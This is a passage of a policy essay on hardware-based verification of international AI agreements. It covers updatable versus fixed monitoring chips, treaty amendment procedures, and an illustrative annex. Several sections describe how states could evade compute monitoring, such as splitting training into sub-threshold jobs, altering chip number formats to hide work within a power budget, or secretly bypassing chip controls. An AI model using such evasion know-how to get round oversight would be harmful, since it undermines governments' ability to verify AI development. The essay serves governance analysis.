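People who favour updatable hardware point to how long it takes to replace chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance features in chips, and four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use, or five and a half to eight years in all. AMC Insights (2026), which argues for a purpose-built AI inspectorate, puts the cycle of AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months and concludes that inspection procedures would need continuous revision. At that rate, AI would go through roughly three to 16 cycles before a new chip feature was widespread. The same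 document observes that the chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 largely still hold because the weapons have not changed much. Even so, inspectors needed new reference data when the Novichok agents were added to the schedules.

Security flaws strengthen the case for updates. Researchers have published several attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, on Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors. If a device with such a flaw could not be updated, every copy would keep it. Cryptography can also become obsolete. The published off-switch design checks licences with a signature method that a large quantum computer could break, and it stores the public keys in permanent memory. If someone built such a computer, the parties would have to replace the chips or trust licences that an attacker could forge.

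A host could reasonably object that frequent updates would leave too little time for review. Under the 1990 test-ban protocol, the host's engineers had 45 days to study the visitors' equipment. If a verification module received a new program every month, a host that took 45 days over each would have to start on the next before finishing the last. Emergency repairs would be the hardest case, because the inspecting party would want the host to approve the program quickly while saying as little as possible about the flaw. The same file could contain both a repair and a new function.

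The advantage of a fixed device is that one examination can remain valid for the device's whole life. The inspecting party could supply two devices and let the host choose one to take apart, as in the test-ban protocol. A commission's vote can't turn a tap with no software into a location tracker, so a legislature that approves the device knows what it has approved. Kütt and Glaser had similar reasons for using the old 6502 processor in their warhead detector.

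Cankaya gives reason to doubt that even a thorough examination can prove a chip has no hidden functions, because a change in its chemical treatment may be practically invisible. Although a fixed chip can't acquire new functions through an update, it can leave the factory with a hidden one. The tap design therefore relies on comparing the outputs of separate devices. A fixed device could also outlast the rule it was built to check, as when a meter still accurately counts training operations after the parties have stopped caring about the number.

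If a host fears new powers more than obsolete rules, it is better to make the parts that collect data, release results or control the chips unchangeable, and to allow updates only to programs that run on sampled data while both sides watch. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar approach, with narrow-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. Limiting updates in this way still leaves a dispute over which programs may run in the auditing room, but a host that loses that dispute gives up less than if the new program could stop its chips.

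### Why the list would keep growing

A device that monitors only training would miss the abilities that a model gains by reasoning for longer during inference. A developer can also train a large teacher model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below a threshold. In April 2026 Ansari found no comprehensive framework for governing inference. By September *Beyond Training* (2026) had proposed a feasibility taxonomy for it. Researchers were therefore already extending monitoring to inference while the hardware for monitoring training was still in development.

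Monitoring inference could require far more from the hardware than monitoring training. A training run is one large job, but a busy data centre may answer requests from millions of people, and an inspector would have to account for every request to show that only approved models were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that this may take new chips, or existing chips refitted with a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. It also recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would reduce what monitors could learn by accident without adding anything to the module.

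Developers can also divide training among several sites. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND researchers that a developer could in theory hide the training of a model called BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations, each below a reporting threshold. The jobs would have to exchange results, but perhaps not often, since the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It remains unclear whether this method can work for the largest models.

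To detect a training run divided among sites, meters would need to record something about the model or the network traffic as well as the number of operations, and someone would need to combine the records to identify the jobs that belong together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even if developers split training among relatively small clusters. These methods would add less to the device.

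Thresholds go out of date. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months, or 3.3 doublings. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶, as some researchers recommend, would therefore restore its original position relative to the leading models for only about 20 months. Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. If a treaty required the threshold to be built into fixed circuits, its parties would have to replace the circuits to raise or lower it.

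The parties could instead test what a model can do, but this would replace a counter with a much more complicated system. The system would have to run the tests securely and confirm that the tested model was the one the developer used, since a cheat might submit a weaker one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of verification mechanisms, warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough for this against a well-resourced state. It also says that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A device that runs capability tests would therefore need regular updates to keep its tests useful.

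An agreement that begins with a simple power meter might end up needing much of the equipment for a full audit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether an inspector could use electricity consumption to check how much computation an operator has declared. The operator controls the chips' speed and number format, which both affect how much computation each unit of energy provides. If a change of format halved the energy per operation, the same electricity could cover the declared work and an equal amount of secret work. The meter by itself therefore puts only a loose limit on secret computation. It also can't show that the declared work took place, so inspectors would have to rerun some of it or ask for a cryptographic proof.

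### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these demands reinforce one another. A host restricts its data because it fears that inspectors will learn something unrelated to the agreement. With less data, inspectors are less certain that the host is complying. Officials and politicians in the inspecting country then use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more fearful.

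AI can speed up the loop by helping inspectors draw conclusions from harmless-looking data. They might use a series of reports that a laboratory has stayed within its limit to work out how often it runs experiments, or records of out-of-service chips to judge how reliable a country's computing equipment is. So a better monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach, because it reassures the inspectors but worries the host just as much.

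The test-ban talks are an example of the political step. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a very large cavity. The technique could work, but how well depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured a country trying to cheat. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught. Scientific work narrowed the range of plausible answers but did not settle how much risk was acceptable.

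Daley proposes a design requirement, *filterability*, to slow the loop. Inspectors should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He cites work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six limited verification tasks. He considers this work a demonstration of method and says it does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

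*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) illustrates how such a limit can work. An AI auditor reads private files inside a protected part of a processor and answers true-or-false questions from the outside party. A cap on the number of questions limits the leak to about 80 bits per session, or ten characters of ordinary text, which is too little to copy a program. But one bit could tell a rival whether a laboratory had started training its next model, and a thousand sessions could release 80,000 bits. The system also has a mode that sends requests to outside AI models such as GPT or Gemini, which a Chinese host would presumably refuse.

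In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more hopeful that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Information barriers and hash-only taps give this view some support, since both separate the answer from the underlying data. But the designers of AVNG found that each protection for the host gave the inspectors something new to check, which is how Daley expects the loop to work.

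Daley's loop does not always continue. The Open Skies negotiators settled for images detailed enough to tell a tank from a truck, and that limit made it easier for governments to share the images. The loop would slow in the same way if both governments agreed early on the smallest violation they needed to detect, because anyone who wanted another function would then have to show that existing equipment could miss a violation of that size. Daley wants joint tests to settle such questions before negotiators commit themselves. Similar work by the Group of Scientific Experts for the test-ban treaty took two decades. For AI, he recommends short, repeated rounds of testing, which governments or independent scientists could begin before there is a treaty.

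## Treaty terms that could keep an AI function list short

Joint tests can show governments what equipment an agreement needs when they sign it. The treaty's rules for changing its technical provisions partly determine how much that equipment grows afterwards. Technical studies of AI verification often leave these rules aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, divides an agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms, but assesses only whether the mechanisms are feasible.

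Existing treaties offer four ways to change technical provisions. One is *tacit acceptance*, in which a change takes effect unless enough governments object by a deadline.

| Route | Example | What can stop a change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full amendment | Safety-at-sea convention of 1960 | Too few governments formally accept it | None of the changes adopted from 1966 to 1973 took effect |
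| Simplified technical change | Chemical Weapons Convention | One objection sends it to a conference of all members | Novichok agents joined the controlled chemicals in 2020 |
| Commission decision | New START | Either government | New limits on American neutron detectors in 2017 |
| Tacit acceptance | Safety-at-sea convention of 1974 | Objections from over a third of members, or from members with half the world's shipping tonnage | Long-range tracking of ships from 2008 |

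### How hard each route is

Full amendment is meant to be difficult. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, a third of the members must support holding a special conference, where a majority of all members must vote for the amendment and none against it. Every government that voted in favour must then ratify it. The rule in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) is almost the same, but a majority must ask for the conference.

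Even without a veto, a change can fail because governments do nothing. Early shipping treaties usually required two-thirds of members to formally accept an amendment. According to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide from the UN's shipping agency, none of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 safety convention received enough acceptances. Governments put the changes into a new convention in 1974.

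The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and members then have 90 days to object. If nobody objects, the change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces its approval. These periods add up to 420 days. *Change to Section B of Part VI*, from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade, records an early change to the Verification Annex. The change covered transfers of 5 milligrams or less of the toxin saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, and it took effect in October 1999.

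The Novichok change took longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed it on 16 October 2018, after the poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The council recommended it in January 2019, but one member objected, so the decision went to the conference that November. The new schedule came into force on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the proposal. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia had objected but changed its position once the others accepted its proposal to add different chemicals. Consensus produced a longer list than the three governments had proposed. The additions may well have been sensible, but the same kind of bargain over a monitoring device would give it two new functions instead of one.

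Both treaties exclude their most intrusive inspections from the simplified procedure. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, these are "challenge inspections", which one member can demand of another. The test-ban treaty excludes all of Part II of its Protocol, which contains the rules for on-site inspections, so adding a new inspection technique would require a full amendment.

Other parts of the test-ban system are easier to change. If the conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance after a further 24 hours, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide it. They could presumably add an instrument to the equipment list this way. The specifications for using the equipment are in an operational manual, which the secretariat can revise with the Executive Council's approval. That would normally take 34 of the council's 51 votes, and the host might not have a seat. The detailed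 rules that determine what an instrument does therefore need the fewest governments to change. Nobody has used any of these procedures, since the treaty is not in force.

According to *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet from the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, the two governments could change New START's protocol through the treaty's consultative commission if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Larger changes had to go to the US Senate. START's commission had worked under a similar limit. This limit protects a legislature better than it protects a host from its own negotiators, because two delegations that both want a new function can agree to call it technical.

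### How ships acquired a tracking function

Ship tracking may be the closest precedent for a location check in an AI chip. In 2000 governments agreed that ships above certain sizes must carry transponders that automatically identify them to other ships and coastal authorities. IMO's *AIS transponders* gives the end of 2004 as the deadline for fitting them. In May 2006 governments added long-range tracking, which lets a state receive the positions of foreign ships up to 1,000 nautical miles off its coast.

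IMO's *Resolution MSC.202(81)* (2006) gave governments until 1 July 2007 to object. Too few did, so the rule came into force six months later and bound even governments that had not noticed the change or had not made up their minds. It applied to existing ships as well as new ones, so owners had to install the function at an upcoming radio survey.

The rule sets a closed list of data. A ship transmits its identity, its position, and the date and time of that position. The captain can switch the system off in exceptional circumstances if it endangers the ship, but must tell the ship's own government. That government can also refuse to share its ships' positions with other coastal states. But governments may receive the data "for security and other purposes as agreed by the Organization", so the same three items could serve a new purpose without any change to the equipment.

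Tacit acceptance suits a treaty with many members that mostly want the same thing. In a treaty between two rivals, a host would have to spot and object to every unwelcome function before a deadline. Voting thresholds also matter less in a small agreement. If only two governments take part, any majority vote must be unanimous, and if three do, two can outvote the third.

### Who would approve changes to AI hardware

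Some AI proposals leave the equipment almost entirely to later decisions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty in which governments would promise to develop infrastructure for monitoring, enforcement and quickly halting dangerous AI development. They would also negotiate to create an organisation that would enforce the treaty, update its two computing thresholds and help develop further measures. The articles on monitoring and emergencies do not require governments to use particular instruments.

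There were good reasons to leave this open in 2023, when there was little verification hardware to name and better algorithms would soon have made any fixed threshold too high. But if one clause authorises both new thresholds and new instruments, a host that accepts the need to update what is forbidden may also have accepted new sensors that change what the inspecting party can learn.

In *Part III* of a study of flexHEGs, the updatable guarantee processors for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine who should authorise rule changes. In their basic scheme, a small group of major states or blocs act as "approvers". A chip accepts an update only if every approver has signed it, so any of them can veto a new rule. The drawbacks are that the approver most willing to take risks sets the limit for everyone, and that adding more approvers slows decisions.

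The alternative is to approve updates by vote. If an update needs seven votes out of ten, a state needs four to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on four, because the others could otherwise write a rule that slows down only that state's chips. Smaller states could share a single approver's seat.

Each update would also expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip that had not received a new one would lock itself. This would ensure that everyone follows the current rules, but it would also give each approver a powerful threat. A government that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign the next update and disable everyone else's.

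This scheme controls who can change the rules but does little to limit what the rules can cover. If a processor runs any program with the right signatures, its function list is open, subject to a veto. Aarne and Petrie consider rules that would restrict future rules, which would come closer to a closed list. They find most of these technically difficult, since nobody knows how to write a precise test for whether a future rule is unfair to one country. A "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive, would be easier. Its simplest version lets owners decline any update, including one that repairs a security flaw.

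### Limits on new functions

If functions can be added to a closed list only by consensus, the host can veto any addition. The inspecting party can still argue that a broad existing entry covers a new function, or offer to accept one of the host's additions in return. A consensus rule also lets either side delay a repair that both need, and nothing can be agreed unless both governments attend. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped taking part in the treaty's commission while promising to respect the central limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. After that, the two governments could not agree on even a minor change to the equipment.

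A stricter rule would make the parties remove one function for every one they add. A list of five functions would then stay at five, with ten pairs that might interact. No arms-control agreement from the 1974 test-ban treaty to New START seems to have contained such a rule, so its effects are guesswork. An inspecting party might pad the first list with unwanted functions to give up later, or describe two functions as one. The rule makes more sense for a long list than a short one. If a module has only four functions and each depends on the others, the parties cannot remove any of them.

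The parties can also insist that a new function go in a separate, removable device. New START inspectors left radiation detectors in the host country in tamper-proof containers, and in September 2012 the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission allowed them to use additional equipment to seal the containers and check the seals. Under the series of decisions that begins with the commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), inspectors could use this equipment only at the point of entry, with an escort present. They could not take it to the inspection site, and the team that brought it had to take it home.

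Because the new function was in a second device, the host did not have to re-examine the detector and could see the second device leave the country. The protection weakens if the second device stays permanently or the two can exchange data. Inspectors may also learn more from the two sets of records together than from either alone. A second device also gives the parties more equipment to examine and maintain, and some functions don't work well at a distance from the detector, such as a location beacon, which shows only its own position.

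### Limits on replacements

Spare parts need their own rule. New START's inspectors could switch to a different model of sealing equipment if it was on the market and available to both parties. The host then had 30 days to consent, or to refuse and explain why. A like-for-like rule such as this lets the parties replace a discontinued part without reopening the whole list, provided the new part must match the old one in what it can do as well as in the result it normally produces. The digital cameras of Open Skies, for example, met the resolution cap but still gave analysts a different kind of record.

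The commission wrote a better test in April 2017, when it revised the list of American neutron detectors. If an examination or routine use showed that a detector could measure any radiation other than neutrons, the parties had to declare it inoperable, and it had to leave the country. The rule applied to what the detector could do, so an inspector could not defend a more capable model by promising not to use the extra function. A similar rule for AI hardware could be expensive, because modern chips usually have more functions than a verification module needs, and a manufacturer might have to make a reduced version for a few thousand customers.

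Designers can go further and fix the module's logic in silicon, so that no update can add a function. Examiners then have to make sure that every copy matches the approved design. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in a thousand in detail. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

With 100 altered devices, the chance that sampling misses them all falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore better at detecting a large scheme than a few altered chips, and it fails if the examiners cannot recognise the alteration. Fixed logic also means that every repair that could have been made in software requires replacing hardware, which is the main argument for updatable designs.

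Even if a module is fixed, the inspecting party can find new uses for it by running the module's reports through new software at home. No rule about the module's chips will prevent that. The only protection is to limit how much the module reports.

### Trials, expiry dates and defaults

A joint trial before adoption lets the host object early, and it also gives both sides a reference for later disputes. In February 2005 the United States showed Russia how it covered the front of a Trident II missile during inspections. Nine years later, the commission agreed on a simple measuring device to confirm that the cover was in the same position. The average of two readings had to be within three centimetres of an agreed figure, which was 23 or 24 centimetres depending on the cover. Before measuring, inspectors could check that the device was equivalent to the one in the demonstration.

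A government can abuse a trial by choosing easy conditions or by postponing it indefinitely. Even without abuse, a long trial is a drawback when the technology changes quickly. For an AI module, the parties could reduce these problems by agreeing beforehand on the workloads, the pass mark and a final date.

If a function has an expiry date, whoever wants to keep it has to argue for renewal. Without an expiry date, a function can stay on the list because nobody has a strong enough reason to reopen the subject. However, officials may come to renew functions automatically, and a host can threaten to let a useful function lapse unless it gets something in return.

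The danger is greater when the whole agreement expires. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) finds little evidence that the two governments made much effort to replace the treaty during its five-year extension. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not responded to Russia's offer to keep observing the central limits informally. When New START expired, both the limits and the legal right to monitor them ended. Putting expiry dates on individual additions would be safer, because they can lapse without ending the original functions.

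The treaty should keep the original functions in force by default if talks fail. Otherwise, either side can use the approaching deadline to demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar rule for their updates. If the approvers could not all agree on a new version, a majority could extend the current one. They point out that with three approvers, two could still work together against the third. If one signature were enough, a government might publicly approve a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for some of its own chips.

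This default favours whichever side prefers the existing list. That will usually be the host, which could then refuse every proposal without losing anything. The inspecting party might accept the default only if the treaty gave it something in return, such as more visits by inspectors while a request was unresolved.

### A one-page annex

The following illustrative annex does not come from any government or published proposal. It covers a module attached to a group of AI servers in a data centre that both governments know about. It combines most of these terms but leaves out the rule that every addition requires a removal.

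1. The module counts arithmetic operations, computes hashes of the data entering and leaving the servers, signs the results and reports them. It must not be capable of anything else.
2. It sends one record an hour, with one count, one hash and one signature, and the record is no longer than 104 bytes. The host receives a copy.
3. The module accepts no programs or signals from outside. Repairs and spare parts arrive as hardware, in duplicate. The host has 30 days to examine one copy, and may refuse the part only if it is unsafe or does something the old part did not.
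4. The parties may raise a limit or add a function only by consensus. A new function requires a joint trial and a separate device, which leaves after two years unless both governments renew it.
5. If the parties cannot agree, the existing list remains in force.

Of the 104 bytes, 8 are for the count, 32 for the hash and 64 for the signature. The module would send 2,496 bytes a day, about as much as a page of typed text. The threshold for a reportable training run is not in the module, so the parties could raise or lower it without changing the hardware.

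Suppose that the inspecting party first asks for **location checking** because it fears that the host will move the servers. The usual check depends on a signal from an outside server, so the request is bigger than it may look for a module that already has a key and can sign messages. Clause 1 does not include this function and clause 3 forbids the incoming signal, so the request falls under clause 4 and the host can refuse it. If the host agrees, the inspecting party gets a separate beacon for two years. Someone still has to confirm that the beacon is in the same place as the servers. Inspectors who visit to do that can see the servers for themselves, so the host might reasonably offer visits instead of a beacon.

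The second request is for **workload classification**, to tell training from inference. Clause 1 keeps a classifier out of the module, but the inspecting party could still analyse the counts at home. Even 24 figures a day might show whether the servers work steadily or follow the daily rhythm of customers' requests. Analysts would probably want much more detail. One reading a second would give them 86,400 figures a day and might reveal how the host organises its training. Clause 2 prevents this, and only consensus under clause 4 can raise the limit. Without clause 2, the inspecting party could gain a new function without changing any entry in clause 1.

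Finally, engineers find that an operator can reset the counter by interrupting the power, and the inspecting party asks for a **security patch**. Clause 3 applies, so the inspecting party delivers two copies of a replacement chip, and the host opens one. Both sides can run the old and new chips on the same recorded data and check that the results differ only when the power fails. If the new chip also keeps a diagnostic log, the host can reject it, since the old one did not. The inspecting party would then have to remove the log and start again.

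The patch shows two weaknesses in the annex. For up to 30 days, the inspecting party would have to rely on a counter it knew the host could reset. A treaty could reduce this risk by allowing extra inspectors into the building until the new chip was in place. A different repair might not qualify as one under the annex. Signatures that resist quantum computers are generally much longer than 64 bytes, so replacing an old signature method with one of these would break the limit in clause 2, and the host could veto the change even though it made the records more trustworthy. The negotiators could leave spare room in the record for longer signatures, but they would have to show that nobody could use it to carry something else.

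### The risk of a list that is too short

The main objection to such an annex is that it could work exactly as written and yet no longer verify anything useful. Computation may become a poor guide to what a model can do, or a cheating state may find a way round the module. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build verification mechanisms that resist an adversary using highly capable AI. The module would stay the same while the attackers' tools improved every few months.

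Aarne and Petrie provide a simple model that shows why this matters. Give the value 1 to keeping the agreement. Let U be the value of winning an AI race, r the risk that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and p the chance that the state that cheats first goes on to win. Cheating does not pay as long as

U × (1 − r) × p < 1

In their example, U is 1.5 and r is 0.1, so the agreement is stable if p is below about 0.74. If a module detects cheating early, p might be 0.6, and the left side is 0.81. If an outdated module gives the cheater a longer head start and p rises to 0.8, the left side is 1.08, and cheating becomes worthwhile. These figures are assumed, and the model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a more realistic model could make cheating more tempting. A short list that lets p rise could therefore endanger the agreement,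 including the host's protection against intrusive equipment.

The safety-at-sea convention of 1960 supports part of the objection, since its amendment rule blocked changes that governments had already adopted. Examples of a government leaving a treaty because the equipment list was too rigid are harder to find. Putin cited American support for Ukraine when he suspended New START. In the Open Skies dispute, American officials complained that Russia's equipment had improved, which is the opposite problem. But these treaties dealt with slower-moving technologies, and a government might well abandon an AI agreement if it found that it could no longer detect a violation.

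Regular reviews could help. The test-ban treaty provides for one ten years after it comes into force, partly to consider new scientific developments, but AI would change greatly in that time. The parties to an AI agreement might hold a review every year or two and publish an estimate of the smallest violation that the existing equipment could still detect. The review should not have the power to add functions, because that would make the list open-ended. Its findings could give the inspecting party evidence for a request under clause 4 and make it harder for the host to deny that anything had changed.

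If the host still refused, the inspecting party would need an option between accepting a useless module and leaving the treaty. The agreement could give it a temporary right to more visits, more samples for re-examination or interviews with staff whenever the review found that the module had fallen below an agreed standard. Many hosts would dislike this more than a new sensor, and that is partly the intention. Under the INF Treaty, the right to open a missile canister gave the Soviets a reason to allow the X-ray scan. Similarly, a host that wanted to protect its privacy and keep the module to four functions would have a reason to propose a better module.
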